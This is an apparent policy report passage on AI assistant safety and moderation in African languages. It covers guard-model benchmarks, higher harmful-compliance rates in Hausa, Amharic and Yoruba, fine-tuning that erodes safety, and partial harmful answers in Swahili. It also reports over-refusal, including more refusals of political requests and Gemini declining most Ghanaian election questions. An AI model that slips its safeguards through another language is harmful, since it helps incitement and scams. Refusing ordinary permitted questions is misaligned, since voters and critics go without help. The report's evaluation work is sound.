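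Nearly all these tweets came from searches for particular words, topics or accounts, so the scores are weak evidence of how the models would do on an ordinary feed. Amharic mBERT's developers reported an F1 of 92% on posts like those it had trained on, but it scored only 68% on new material in Chala's audit. Muhammad and colleagues say that nobody should use models built on their data to remove posts automatically, and that native or near-native speakers should check the results.

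GPT-4o is now old, and there seems to be no public test of 2026 models on hateful posts in Amharic, Hausa or similar languages. The nearest evidence comes from Tonneau and colleagues, who had three people label each of 540,000 tweets sampled from a single day in September 2022. The eight languages they studied included Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish, but none spoken mainly in sub-Saharan Africa. They tested several classifiers and GPT-5.1, a much newer OpenAI model. None could find most of the hate without also flagging much harmless content. GPT-5.1 caught a high share of hateful tweets, but only a very small share of the tweets it flagged were hateful. The models did especially poorly outside European languages.

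GPT-5.1 received no examples in that test, and newer models may be more precise. Tonneau and colleagues doubt that better models will fully solve the problem, because people also disagree about where an insult becomes hate speech. Their labellers agreed most on explicit calls to kill, so that limit matters less there. A model that reliably caught only those calls would still be valuable in a civil war.

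### Guard models for AI assistants

AI assistants need similar software to screen requests and answers. The AfriGuard test, which pairs harmful and harmless requests in ten African languages, included several guard models built for this. Azime and colleagues report that nearly half of these guard models had an F1 score of 53.1% or less at telling the two apart. Half of the requests were harmful, so random guessing would score about 50%.

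Llama Guard and WildGuard tended to let harmful requests through, while most of the other guard models blocked too many harmless ones. A company that switched guard models might therefore miss fewer harmful requests only because the new model blocked more requests of every kind.

General-purpose models did better. The best open-weight model, a 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen adapted to African languages, scored 90.6%, and commercial models made few errors of either kind. Models did much worse at naming the type of harm. The best commercial models averaged 54% across ten categories, and no guard model averaged more than 33%. These mistakes matter if a company wants to treat a threat of violence differently from a copyright violation.

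Azime and colleagues also trained a small guard model, with 270 million parameters, on their own data. It performed competitively with Google's ShieldGemma 9B, which is more than 30 times as large but averaged only 53.1% in the African languages. The small model had an advantage, because Grok had written both its training requests and the test requests. The training data seems useful for other models too, since it raised the score of Tiny Aya Earth, another small model, from 75.5% to 86.8% in African languages.

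*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a guard model can apply rules written for a particular country. It started with questions from 155 doctors, lawyers, religious leaders and other professionals in six African countries. One question concerned a belief among young Nigerian smokers that their age protects them from harm. GPT-5 wrote five to eight rules for how an assistant should handle each question. Other models then wrote one conversation in which the assistant followed the rules and another in which it broke at least one. Google Translate put the rules and conversations into ten African languages, none of them Ethiopian.

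| Model | Everything in English | African-language conversation, English rules | Everything in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-3.1 (general) | 98.4% | 83.1% | 80.6% |
| Llama-3.3 70B (general) | 98.5% | 87.6% | 76.5% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B (guard) | 97.3% | 84.9% | 78.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B (guard) | 95.1% | 81.5% | 52.0% |
| CultureGuard 8B (guard) | 86.8% | 69.9% | 67.0% |
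| PolyGuard 7B (guard) | 58.3% | 60.5% | 60.9% |
| NeMoGuard 8B (guard) | 36.9% | 1.8% | 1.4% |

These are F1 scores. NeMoGuard, CultureGuard and PolyGuard use fixed categories of harm and were not designed to follow rules supplied by the user, which may explain some of their low scores even in English. NeMoGuard's drop from 36.9% in English to 1.4% in Hausa is still alarming, because a developer who saw the English score might expect a weak filter in Hausa but would in effect have none. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard did much worse than the smaller one when everything was in an African language, so larger models were not always better.

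Most of the models did better with English rules, so a developer might reasonably leave the rules in English, though poor translations may have caused part of the difference by making the rules harder to apply. In some languages, Google Translate translated the rules much less accurately than the conversations. Abdullahi and colleagues discarded the worst translations, but native speakers checked only 20 pairs in each of four languages.

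Both tests concern conversations with an assistant, which are usually clearer than social media posts. Someone asking for help with a scam has to say what they want, but a post may express hate indirectly, through a proverb.

### Ranking posts for people to read

The strongest argument for automation is that imperfect software may be better than none. Meta had no ordinary reviewers for Igbo, so even a weak Igbo classifier could have found posts that Meta would otherwise have learned about only from user reports. Software is also cheap enough to run on every post.

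Automated moderation is also much better at ranking posts than at making the final decision. In the study by Tonneau and colleagues, the 3.2% of tweets that the best classifier for each language scored highest included about half of all hateful tweets. The random sample of Nigerian tweets shows the same pattern.

They also simulated how many reviewers such a system would need. About 1,000 reviewers could prevent most engagement with hateful German tweets, while Arabic would need at least ten times as many for a similar result. This is partly because Arabic has more tweets, and partly because the software is worse at ranking them, so reviewers have to read further down the list. By that reasoning, a language with a poor classifier needs more reviewers for each hateful post, yet platforms tend to give such languages fewer.

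Reducing engagement with hateful tweets by 80% would have cost about 1.3% of Twitter's yearly revenue for English and 7.9% for all eight languages together. Tonneau and colleagues call this feasible. Nearly 8% is a lot for one type of violation, but they deliberately assumed slow and expensive review, with three people reading each tweet. Twitter's actual moderation achieved little at the time. Five months after the September day studied, 80% of hateful tweets were still online, and in the samples from the United States, Nigeria and Kenya, they were hardly more likely to have disappeared than other tweets.

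How accurate software has to be also depends on what happens after it flags something. *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread* (2026) describes an experiment that used the classifier from *NaijaHate* to find Nigerians who had posted, shared or liked ethnic hate at least twice. When people checked 50 of those users by hand, about 80% had clearly done so. Showing a message against hate to the roughly one in five users flagged by mistake does little damage, but banning them would be indefensible.

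### What software can't do without local people

Hateful language changes over time, and meanings vary from place to place. Muhammad and colleagues give the example of "aboki", which means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south. The tweets they collected end in 2023, so a classifier trained on them has no examples of a nickname that appeared during the current election campaign. A large language model is easier to update, because someone can add the new term to its instructions the same day. But someone who speaks the language has to notice the term first.

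People also mix languages in a single post, and *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) points out that most safety tests include no such text. A model could therefore do well in separate tests of Swahili and English but fail on the mixture that many young people in Nairobi use.

Replacing reviewers with software also makes it harder to hold a company to account, partly because local moderators were the Kenyan court's main ground for hearing the Meareg case. Appeals also suffer, because software that decides an appeal against its own flag will probably repeat its mistake. Chala therefore recommends appeals that do not depend on the original classifier, and such appeals require people who can read the post.

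Employing more moderators would expose more people to disturbing material, and the diagnoses of trauma among moderators in Nairobi are a serious argument for automation. But the most disturbing material is often video, which software can frequently recognise without knowing the language. Threats, coded insults and counterspeech depend much more on words. Platforms could therefore leave most graphic videos to software and have people review the posts whose meaning depends on language. Meta already divides the work roughly this way in Europe, and Amharic and Hausa need at least as much human review because their moderation software is weaker.

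## What the platform record does and does not show about AI assistants

Moderation failed in similar ways in Myanmar, Ethiopia, Kenya and Nigeria, but the countries differed in what made the failures dangerous and in who could press for fixes.

| | Myanmar | Ethiopia | Kenya | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderation capacity | One Burmese-speaking reviewer in 2014 | No Amharic or Afan Oromo classifier when war broke out | Swahili reviewers in Nairobi, with seconds for each post | No ordinary Igbo reviewers in 2024 |
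| Who exposed failures | Activists and reporters | A former employee, campaigners and volunteers | Moderators, campaigners and a researcher | The Oversight Board |
| What Meta did after publicity | Hired dozens of reviewers and repaired its handling of Burmese text | Extended its classifiers to four languages | Improved its filters, by its own account | Removed the video of two beaten men and promised better language detection |
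| Published accuracy for local languages | None | None | None | None |
| What set the country apart | An army ran much of the hate campaign | The government was fighting a civil war | Courts agreed to hear claims, and moderators worked locally | A regulator had takedown powers, and the government had banned Twitter |

Myanmar and Ethiopia fit the pattern of launching first and adding safeguards later. Kenya fits less well because it had reviewers, and Facebook approved calls for beheading as readily in English as in Swahili. Weak commercial incentives are a plausible cause in all four countries, but nobody has seen the company weigh revenue against safety for any of these languages.

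Outsiders exposed the failures in every case, but this is partly a selection effect. If Facebook had noticed a gap in some other language and quietly fixed it, nobody would have written a report about it. Leaked documents also show that Facebook's staff knew about several of the gaps, so outsiders often did more to pressure the company than to inform it. Nearly all the evidence concerns Meta, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google may behave better or worse.

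The differences between the countries also matter for AI. In Myanmar and Ethiopia, the most powerful people spreading hatred had plenty of writers, so an assistant's refusal to help would have hardly hindered them. A Kenyan court would have less reason to hear a claim like the one over Meareg's death if the developer had no moderators in the country.

State pressure may affect people in more countries through an assistant than through a platform. For the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), researchers asked ten models, in English, to write protest flyers and satirical limericks about governments and leaders. The models refused 34% of requests about five places that punish political criticism and 14% of requests about five that do not. None of these places was in Africa, and the Board could not determine the cause of the difference. But the researchers sent their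 requests from Australia, where laws against such criticism did not apply. A platform can limit a block to the country whose law forbids the post, but a tendency to refuse that a model learned in training affects everyone who uses it, including exiles.

In ITWeb Africa's *Bias in AI chatbots triggers African concern*, the compliance specialist Testimony Akinkunmi argues that Nigeria's Twitter ban still makes companies wary of retaliation when they design political safeguards. This is a plausible opinion rather than a finding about any model.

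### Where the analogy breaks down

*Inaccuracies, omissions, and bullshit* (Jang, McGregor and Neill, 2026) applies theories of platform governance and content moderation to ChatGPT, because the companies that own language models also shape what people learn about politics. The comparison is reasonable for influence, but less so for how harm happens and how a company can repair it.

A platform spreads what users write, and its software may show one post to millions of people. An assistant writes the text itself, usually for one person, who still has to post it somewhere before others see it. Platform moderators may catch it then, though the chance is poor in Tigrinya. The developer is also harder to excuse. The Rohingya claims failed in American courts because users had written the posts, and that argument applies poorly to text the company's own product wrote.

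Because conversations with an assistant are private, outsiders can't collect harmful ones the way activists in Myanmar collected hateful pages. But an assistant is much easier than a platform to test for weaknesses before anyone is harmed. Researchers could never run Facebook's Amharic classifier, so Global Witness had to submit fake adverts to test the platform's moderation. Anyone with a subscription can put the same request to an assistant in ten languages and compare the answers.

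Repairs can also be much quicker. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) tested three models in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in languages with plenty of text, but only 43.9% in low-resource languages. A direction inside each model, learned from the languages with plenty of text, still separated harmful requests from harmless ones in the low-resource languages. But scores along that direction were lower overall there, so many harmful requests fell below the level at which the model usually refuses.

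If that is the cause, a developer can use a few examples to reset the threshold for each language without retraining the model. But when given 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language, one existing method still let too many harmful requests through, and another refused too many harmless ones. Oppong and colleagues also found almost no overlap between the English refusal direction and its counterparts in Amharic, Hausa and Twi, so the repair may not work equally well in those languages. Still, a platform has no comparable shortcut, because even with a better classifier it has to work out from each post whether "cockroaches" means insects or Tigrayans.

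Facebook can delete a post years after it appears, but a developer cannot repair copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. *BYOL* (2026), which presents a method for adding languages to existing models, warns that further training can undo the safety training of open-weight models. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, describes an experiment in which training on new languages weakened a model's safety even though all the training examples were harmless. An African start-up that teaches a downloaded model better Hausa could therefore make it less safe without knowing.

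A model that learns a language better may give more harmful answers, as Grok did in Amharic, but this is not inevitable. Akinode and colleagues also tested requests that mixed an African language with English, as many people do in conversation. The models understood these requests better and deflected less often, yet average harmful compliance was lower for each of six models, by between 1 and 8 percentage points. The English words may have helped trigger safety training done in English, so the result is only indirect evidence about a model that has learned better Amharic.

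### The same neglect will recur

People who expect AI companies to repeat the platforms' record have a strong argument from incentives. Lucas and colleagues argue that unless companies treat multilingual safety as a core requirement, they will rationally underinvest in smaller languages. They cite research that found the same exchange can cost up to 5.6 times as much in some non-Latin scripts, because tokenizers split the text into more pieces. A company offering a free assistant in Amharic may therefore pay more to serve people who bring in less revenue. Safety testing in Amharic would add to the cost, and few customers elsewhere would notice if the company skipped it.

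Claude Haiku 4.5 is the best evidence for this view because it looked safe in English but not in Yoruba, and outside researchers published the result. Small open-weight models also did badly in African languages, and people and organisations with little money are more likely to depend on cheap models.

The parallel with Facebook is weaker in one respect, because technology companies have helped pay for the tests that expose the problem. Azime and colleagues had support from Google.org, Google's charitable arm, and three of the six TukaBench researchers work at Microsoft. Meta, by contrast, refused an independent assessment of its moderation in Ethiopia. But supporting research is much cheaper than delaying a product, and both groups tested models that were already available.

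This view would look wrong if developers began publishing refusal, compliance and deflection rates for languages such as Hausa and Amharic before release, for their cheap models as well as their best ones. It would be even stronger evidence against this view if a company held back a product because of a bad result in Yoruba that no journalist had asked about.

### Newer models are closing the gap

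Safety in African languages may improve as a by-product of general progress, even if companies care little about those languages. GPT-5.2 complied with far fewer harmful requests than GPT-4o, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored almost as well in African languages as in English. Open-weight models have improved as well. In TukaBench, Qwen 3.5 27B complied with 7.9% of harmful requests in African languages, slightly less than GPT-5.2. However, GPT-4.1 judged the answers, and its labels were often unreliable.

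Better evidence comes from questions with definite answers, where a judge only has to compare two facts. *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models 100 questions about official statistics in English, Nigerian Pidgin, Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba, using the same questions for Nigeria, Britain and the United States. On the British and American questions, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 kept nearly all of their English accuracy when asked in a Nigerian language, while Qwen3 and Mistral Large 3 kept only about a third of theirs. Asking in Hausa or Yoruba therefore no longer does much to stop the strongest models from retrieving a fact they know.

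However, improvements in the strongest models do not help people who use weaker ones. Claude Sonnet 5, which is newer than Haiku, complied with harmful requests about as often in African languages as in English (10.8% against 9.4%), but its refusal rate fell from 83% in English to 63% in African languages because it deflected many more requests. Researchers have also mostly tested languages with relatively large amounts of text. Africa has roughly 2,000 languages, and good results in Swahili are weak evidence of good results in smaller ones such as Igala.

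The optimists' prediction that general progress will be enough is easy to test. It would be wrong if the next generation of models understood Tigrinya or Afan Oromo much better but also complied with more harmful requests. A new low-cost model that repeated Haiku's results in Yoruba would also count against the prediction, though less so if its successor quickly fixed the problem.

### Poor service is the main harm

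One view is that debates about refusals focus on a rare misuse, asking an assistant to write incitement. People more often ask about a sick child or where to vote, and on this view the debates overlook those who get a wrong answer or none. The evidence varies considerably by subject and is strongest for health.

*Safety That Does Not Transfer* (Oladimeji, Olawuyi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 12 questions about malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis in English and Hausa. In one question, a tuberculosis patient who felt well after two months asked whether to stop treatment, which normally lasts six months. Two fluent Hausa speakers scored each answer against Nigerian treatment guidelines, from 2 for correct to −1 for actively harmful.

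| Models | English | Hausa |
|---|---|---|
| Five small models that run on local computers | 1.57 | −0.03 |
| One leading model, reached through Google's Gemini service | 2.00 | 1.75 |

Two of the small models had extra medical training, which did not help them in Hausa. One of these, MedGemma, failed to answer most Hausa questions within the time limit, and Llama 3.1 answered a substantial minority of them in Swahili. The raters had only 128 answers to score and agreed poorly on which ones were harmful. Their correctness scores are more reliable. The second rater scored the small models slightly above zero in Hausa, still far below the leading model.

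A refusal test would miss this failure, because the patient needs a correct answer, not a refusal. Fluent bad advice in Hausa is worse than nonsense, which may do little damage if the patient recognises it and asks somebody else. Lemofouet and colleagues' review cites a case in which an open-weight OpenAI model, asked in Hausa, described toxic local products as safe for people.

Building a model for local languages does not guarantee better service. *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI* (2026) tested N-ATLaS, a model that Nigeria's government helped develop. The model correctly diagnosed 85% of patients when they were described in standard English, but 55% when the same patients were described in Pidgin. For half the patients, its Pidgin diagnosis differed from its English one. Judging from the scores, the test probably included only about 20 patients, so the size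 of the drop is uncertain.

When AI assistants get facts about African countries wrong, the main problem is often missing information rather than language. In the test by Afolabi and colleagues, the eight models averaged 49 to 50% on British and American statistics in English, but 20% on Nigerian ones. No model answered more than 31% of the Nigerian questions correctly in any language. Letting the models answer in English when asked in a Nigerian language changed the average by less than two points, so the errors came mostly from missing facts. Afolabi and colleagues suspect that the figures are in tables inside PDF reports, which models learn from poorly, and recommend giving assistants access to the official tables.

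The test is narrow, since 81 of its 100 Nigerian answers come from one health survey. Most people never ask for a national fertility rate, though journalists and officials do. When Afolabi and colleagues questioned Claude Opus 5 in English about all 54 African countries, it scored 26% on statistics but 98% on politics. The politics score undercuts any claim that assistants know nothing about African politics, but those questions were about simple facts such as who leads a country. Faith Mpara, a technology policy specialist, told ITWeb Africa that there is far less online material about the Tigray war than about comparable Western events, and a model could name Ethiopia's prime minister correctly while giving a one-sided account of that war.

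Election tests found bigger gaps between languages, but the tests are old. Democracy Reporting International's *Bots on Ballots* tested four assistants on 11 questions before Ghana's vote in December 2024. ChatGPT answered eight correctly in English, two in Akan and none in Ga. Claude answered six correctly in English and nine each in Akan and Dagbani. The study asked each question only once, so small differences mean little, but ChatGPT's drop is too large to dismiss. Gemini declined to answer 73% of the time, which leaves voters without help but does not misinform them.

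AfricTivistes' *Bots Do Lie* (2025) describes a similar test of five assistants in April 2025, with questions in French and Wolof about Senegal's parliamentary election five months earlier. None of the assistants took account of recent political developments. Web search has since made that kind of failure less likely, at least in French. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six assistants with web search on same-day BBC reports. On multiple-choice questions, accuracy was roughly 90% for reports from the BBC's French-language service for Africa, about the same as for English reports. Accuracy fell by 16 to 17 points on average when the assistants had to answer in their own words.

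The assistants scored only 79% in Hindi, although it has hundreds of millions of speakers. They wrote fluent Hindi but often found the wrong source, citing English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news outlet. Suzgun and colleagues tested no African language. Hausa has less news online than Hindi, so search may well work worse in Hausa, even for a model that writes it perfectly.

Assistants also make many mistakes about elections elsewhere. *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reported factual errors in nearly 36% of four leading assistants' answers about elections. A high error rate in Wolof is therefore evidence of unequal service only if the same questions get more accurate answers in English or French.

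The argument that poor service is the main harm is strong for small models and for health, but weaker for the best models, which answered the Hausa medical questions well. It also relies on an assumption about how people use assistants, and there seem to be no public usage figures by African language. If most Hausa speakers who use assistants write to them in English, tests in Hausa exaggerate the harm, although the missing Nigerian statistics would still affect these users. If investigators traced an attack on a village to messages an assistant had written in Hausa, that one failure to refuse could outweigh a great many wrong answers about polling hours.

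## Choices for releasing an AI assistant in an African language

Companies usually release an assistant in Hausa without deciding to do so separately. Their model has learned some Hausa from its training text, and Hausa speakers start using it. The company may later translate the menus or advertise that the assistant supports Hausa, but by then people have been getting answers in the language for months.

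### Which languages the makers list

OpenAI's *How to change your language setting in ChatGPT* lists Amharic, Somali and Swahili, but not Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo or Afan Oromo. It also lists Icelandic, which has fewer than 400,000 speakers. Claude's menus are not available in any African language, according to Anthropic's *How to use Claude in your preferred language*, though users can chat in any language. *Gemini Advanced now available in Swahili* (Keverenge, 2024) reported that Google added Swahili to Gemini Advanced, then the paid version of its assistant, in May 2024. Gemini's voice input now covers more than 70 languages, but Android Authority's *The Gemini app's mic just got a major upgrade for multilingual users* could not establish which ones.

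Meta AI, the assistant inside WhatsApp and Facebook, became available to Nigerians in April 2024, according to Techeconomy's *Meta AI Now Available to Nigerian Users, Six Other African Countries* (2024). Three months later, Meta added support for French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish, but no African language (Harris, *Meta AI is multilingual now*, 2024).

Nigeria's government has backed two AI products. N-ATLaS is an open-weight model for Hausa, Igbo, Yoruba and Nigerian-accented English. GovGuide Nigeria, a web service that answers questions about government services by voice or text, started in May 2026. Meta built it with the communications ministry, a state AI centre and a local company, Publica AI, using Meta's Llama models, according to TechCabal's *Nigeria launches Meta-backed AI chatbot for government information access* (2026).

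| Product | Which of Amharic, Afan Oromo, Hausa, Igbo, Swahili and Yoruba its makers list |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Amharic, Swahili |
| Claude | None |
| Gemini | Swahili, since 2024 |
| Meta AI | None among those added in July 2024 |
| N-ATLaS | Hausa, Igbo, Yoruba |
| GovGuide Nigeria | Hausa, Igbo, Yoruba |

Google and Meta may have added more languages since 2024. The language lists for ChatGPT and Claude cover menus and give little information about what the models can do. OpenAI says its models are "optimized for English" but tells developers they can write requests in any language. Similarly, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that government testers from several countries found that an open-weight model could answer in other languages even though its maker officially listed only English.

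Reliable figures on how much people use each assistant in Ethiopia, Kenya and Nigeria are hard to find. In Nigeria, Meta AI probably reaches the most people because it is built into apps they already have. But many of them may never open it, and even an accurate count of users would not show which language they write in.

### What developers disclose about safety

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) reports how the model handled harmful requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. Many Africans speak Arabic or French, but the list includes none of the six languages in the table above. Anthropic also reports only averages across all seven languages. The model avoided giving harmful help in 94.67% of cases through the API, which other companies use to build products on Claude, and in 99.53% on Claude's own website, where Anthropic adds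 safety instructions.

If each language had the same number of requests, an average of 94.67% could come from scores of about 95% in every language, or from 70% in one and nearly 99% in the other six. With the website's higher average, none of the seven languages could have scored below about 96.7%.

A local developer, such as a start-up in Addis Ababa, that used Anthropic's API without writing safety instructions would start with about eleven times the failure rate of Anthropic's website. Anthropic tested both without the extra safeguards it applies in production, so actual rates should be lower. Safety instructions take very little effort to write, but the start-up would have to test whether they work in Amharic.

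Other developers disclose no more than this about individual languages. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* has one line on "multilingual safety", which reports a change of less than 0.2 percentage points from the previous model but doesn't give that model's score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) breaks down the results of its main content-safety tests by type of harm, but not by language.

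Anthropic does publish results by language for general knowledge. These figures from Anthropic's *Multilingual support* show each model's score as a percentage of its own English score:

| Model | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.2% | 98.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98.3% | 96.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.9% | 93.6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 94.0% | 87.0% |

In an earlier version of Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, older models' Yoruba scores were between 46% and 79% of their English scores. Anthropic has since changed the test, which may explain part of the improvement but can't explain all of a rise this large. The newer results also supersede a 2025 study, cited in Global Voices' *Africa has 2,000 languages. AI content moderation knows fewer than 20* (2026), which found that language models handled only Amharic, Swahili, Afrikaans and Malagasy with any consistency.

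The table shows that a large developer can test its cheapest model in Yoruba and publish the result. It covers factual knowledge, which is different from refusing harmful requests, as results from the older Haiku 4.5 showed. Developers could publish Yoruba safety results in the same form.

### Testing with native speakers

Testing by native speakers before release is probably the best first step, because a developer can't choose sensibly among the other options without knowing how the model fails.

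Vij and colleagues describe a testing exercise that is a useful template. Government bodies from Singapore, Kenya, Japan and elsewhere translated about 700 English requests into nine languages, including Swahili, and gave them to two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. An AI judge assessed the answers, and people who spoke each language checked its verdicts. Answers in other languages were generally somewhat less acceptable than those in English, but stayed within roughly 10 to 15% of the English results. In Swahili, the models sometimes opened with a warning and then gave part of the harmful instructions anyway. A scoring program that looks for "I can't help with that" would count such an answer as a refusal.

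Vij and colleagues acknowledge that most results come from a single run, that few people checked each language, and that literal translations often missed the local setting. Both models are also now old. The exercise still shows that a government agency can run such a test without owning a large model, and that Kenya has people who know how to do so.

At the $0.20 per label that Akinode and colleagues paid, having three speakers judge each of 1,000 answers would cost $600 for each model and language. Paying ten times as much, which might be fairer for reading requests about murder and rape, would raise this to $6,000. Writing good requests and managing the testers would add to the cost. The total would still be trivial for OpenAI or Google, but it could be a serious expense for a start-up in Kano.

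Testing with fewer requests saves little and makes the results much less precise. If a model fulfils 12% of harmful requests, a test with 100 requests has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points either way, which is too wide to compare two versions of a model. With 1,000 requests, the margin falls to about 2 points.

Developers can start with an existing test, the *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark* from GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body. It contains 4,216 adversarial requests written by 307 contributors. A third are in Swahili and more than a fifth in Hausa, but only 3.3%, or about 140, are in Amharic, and Afan Oromo is not among the benchmark's eight most common languages. A good score on any public test also means little if developers have trained their models on it, so testers should keep some requests private.

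Time is a harder problem than money. Anthropic published its safety results for Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and by early December its language table covered Fable 5.2. A test that takes two months to organise would produce results for a model that the company was about to replace. A permanent panel of paid speakers in each language, with an AI judge to grade routine answers, could test each model soon enough. The panel should include people from different regions and different sides of a conflict, since the experts who labelled posts from the Tigray war missed meanings that colleagues from elsewhere recognised at once.

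### A minimum score for each language

Testing changes little if a company can release the model regardless of the results. If the company set a minimum score before the test, a bad result in Amharic would be as much of an obstacle to release as a bad one in English.

The choice of measure matters more than the exact cutoff. Akinode and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on harmful requests written in Nigeria. It fulfilled 9.3% of them in English and 11.9% in Amharic, so it would pass a rule that allowed three percentage points more than in English. But the share it failed to refuse outright, either because it helped or because it missed the point, rose from 16.9% in English to 43.1% in Amharic. A minimum score therefore needs at least two parts, one for harmful answers and one for understanding, because a model that wrote only gibberish would pass the first. Testers can measure understanding with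 harmless requests.

A single limit for every kind of harm would also be crude, because helping with exam fraud is much less serious than writing a call to burn a neighbour's house. For the worst categories, a developer might require that fewer than 2% of requests get a harmful answer. To be 95% confident of that, testers would have to send about 150 such requests without getting one harmful answer, which is feasible.

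If a strict minimum applies only to "supported" languages, companies could comply by taking a language off their list. This would not protect users, because the model would still answer in that language. The minimum should apply to any language that a significant number of people use with the assistant, whether or not it is listed. Developers can estimate these numbers from their own logs, though with some error for languages that their software confuses.

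A global company can't test an assistant in every African language, but six or ten would be a reasonable start and would cover far more people than its current tests do.

### What a filter would catch: a worked example

A developer who can't retrain the model can put a filter in front of it. Suppose an assistant receives one million messages a day in Amharic, and 0.1% of them are harmful requests. Both numbers are invented. Suppose also that the model fulfils 12% of harmful requests, roughly the rate Akinode and colleagues found for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 5 in Amharic, and that the filter catches the same share of harmful requests as the classifier Chala tested caught of hateful posts.

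| Step | With the Amharic recall | With the Afan Oromo recall |
|---|---|---|
| Messages per day (assumed) | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Harmful requests, at 0.1% (assumed) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmful answers without a filter, at 12% | 120 | 120 |
| Recall of the filter | 64% | 17% |
| Harmful answers that remain | about 43 | about 100 |

So the better filter would stop 77 harmful answers a day and the worse one about 20.

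This calculation is only an illustration. Nobody has published the real share of harmful requests, and the 120 harmful answers would become 12 if that share were 0.01%, or 1,200 if it were 1%. The 12% comes from requests chosen to be difficult, so ordinary harmful requests would probably succeed less often. It also depends on an AI judge that often disagreed with Amharic speakers. The recall figures are for hateful posts on social media. A request for help with a mobile-money scam contains no hate, so a filter trained on hateful posts would not have learned to flag it.

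The calculation also assumes that the filter misses harmful requests at random. But the filter and the model may fail on the same requests, for example when neither recognises a local insult, and more than 43 harmful answers would then get through.

The main drawback of a filter is false alarms. If it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless messages, it would block about 9,990 of them a day, or 130 for every harmful answer it stopped. That tradeoff is poor if the filter refuses to answer flagged messages, but much better if it sends them to a stronger, more expensive model for review, because that model would have to read only about 1% of the traffic.

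The AfriGuard results suggest that better training data would help with both kinds of error. Buyers should also check what a general "multilingual" score measures. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* gives results for its guard model in 14 languages, but OpenAI notes that they come from a knowledge test in a chat setting and do not directly measure how well the model classifies content.

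### Limits on election and image features

Some restrictions work even if the model doesn't understand the request very well. A company can block realistic images of candidates for the last weeks of a campaign, as Microsoft has promised to do in its own products for Nigeria's January vote. A company can also answer questions about where or when to vote with a link to the electoral commission's website.

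These limits take little effort to set up, and they suit a period when nobody has time to correct a mistake. But people who want to fake a picture can use open-weight software instead, so the limits mostly stop casual users. A block on candidates' names has to cover every spelling, including those in Ge'ez script for Ethiopian politicians. An assistant that refuses to discuss elections at all can't help voters.

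A rule against discussing "sensitive" election topics also carries a political risk because it protects whoever is in office, since most criticism targets them. Companies can reduce that risk by restricting only narrow functions, such as generating realistic images of candidates or cloning their voices, while still allowing arguments about them. They should also announce in advance when the restrictions will end.

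### Reports from users and work for fact-checkers

With a reporting button in Hausa, users could report wrong medical advice, answers in the wrong language and harmless questions that a filter blocked, but users who ask for incitement won't report it. A developer should also accept reports from people outside the conversation, such as someone who receives a threatening message that an assistant seems to have written.

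The staff cost would be modest. If one in 10,000 messages led to a report and each report took five minutes to review, a million messages a day would produce a little over eight hours of work, or about one reader's shift. A real service would need several people to cover illness, weekends and disputed cases.

Reviewers have to know the language they are reviewing. Global Voices describes a former moderator who barely understood the videos he judged and relied largely on how many people had reported them.

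Paying fact-checkers to test the assistant makes sense. They can't label false answers one by one, as they do false posts for Meta, because they can't see private conversations. But they know which rumours return at every election, and could ask the assistant about them in Hausa or Amharic each month. Checking 100 questions in six languages, at five minutes per answer, would take 50 hours. This small contract would find mistakes that a test of refusals misses.

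Funding from AI companies would create the same conflict of interest as funding from Meta, and could stop just as suddenly. Multi-year contracts that guarantee the right to publish the findings would reduce both problems. A fund that several companies pay into would be better still, because no single company could punish a critical report by leaving.

### Publishing results by language

Once a developer has run the tests, publishing the results takes little extra work. A hospital in Kano could then see that a cheap model does badly in Hausa before using it with patients.

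Developers may worry, with some reason, that publishing a table of the languages in which an assistant's safeguards are weak would help attackers. But attackers can already try ten languages in an afternoon, while speakers of those languages don't know about the weakness. A company could publish the failure rates without the test requests and, if a weakness is severe, take a fixed period such as 90 days to repair it before publishing.

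Publishing results for each language would matter especially for products built on somebody else's model. Akinode and colleagues found that Llama 4 Maverick gave harmful answers to 7% of the JailbreakBench requests in English, 9% in Hausa, 22% in Igbo and 27% in Yoruba. GovGuide Nigeria uses the same four languages, though it may run on a different Llama model, and a service that answers only questions about government has less scope for harm. Its users would still benefit from seeing its own results in each language.

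Companies that choose their own tests can choose easy ones. Their figures would be more useful if they used a common set of requests, had native speakers check a sample, and reported harmful answers, refusals and misunderstandings separately.

### What the law requires

Existing African laws apply to AI assistants mostly through their rules on personal data. Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 and Nigeria's of 2023 both require an impact assessment before a company processes personal data in ways likely to put people's rights at high risk. An assistant that stores questions about HIV or political views could well need one. But neither law sets a safety standard for answers in Swahili or Hausa. Nigeria's platform code covers posts and removals, so it is poorly suited to private conversations. The African Union's Continental AI Strategy, which member states endorsed in July 2024, is non-binding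 guidance.

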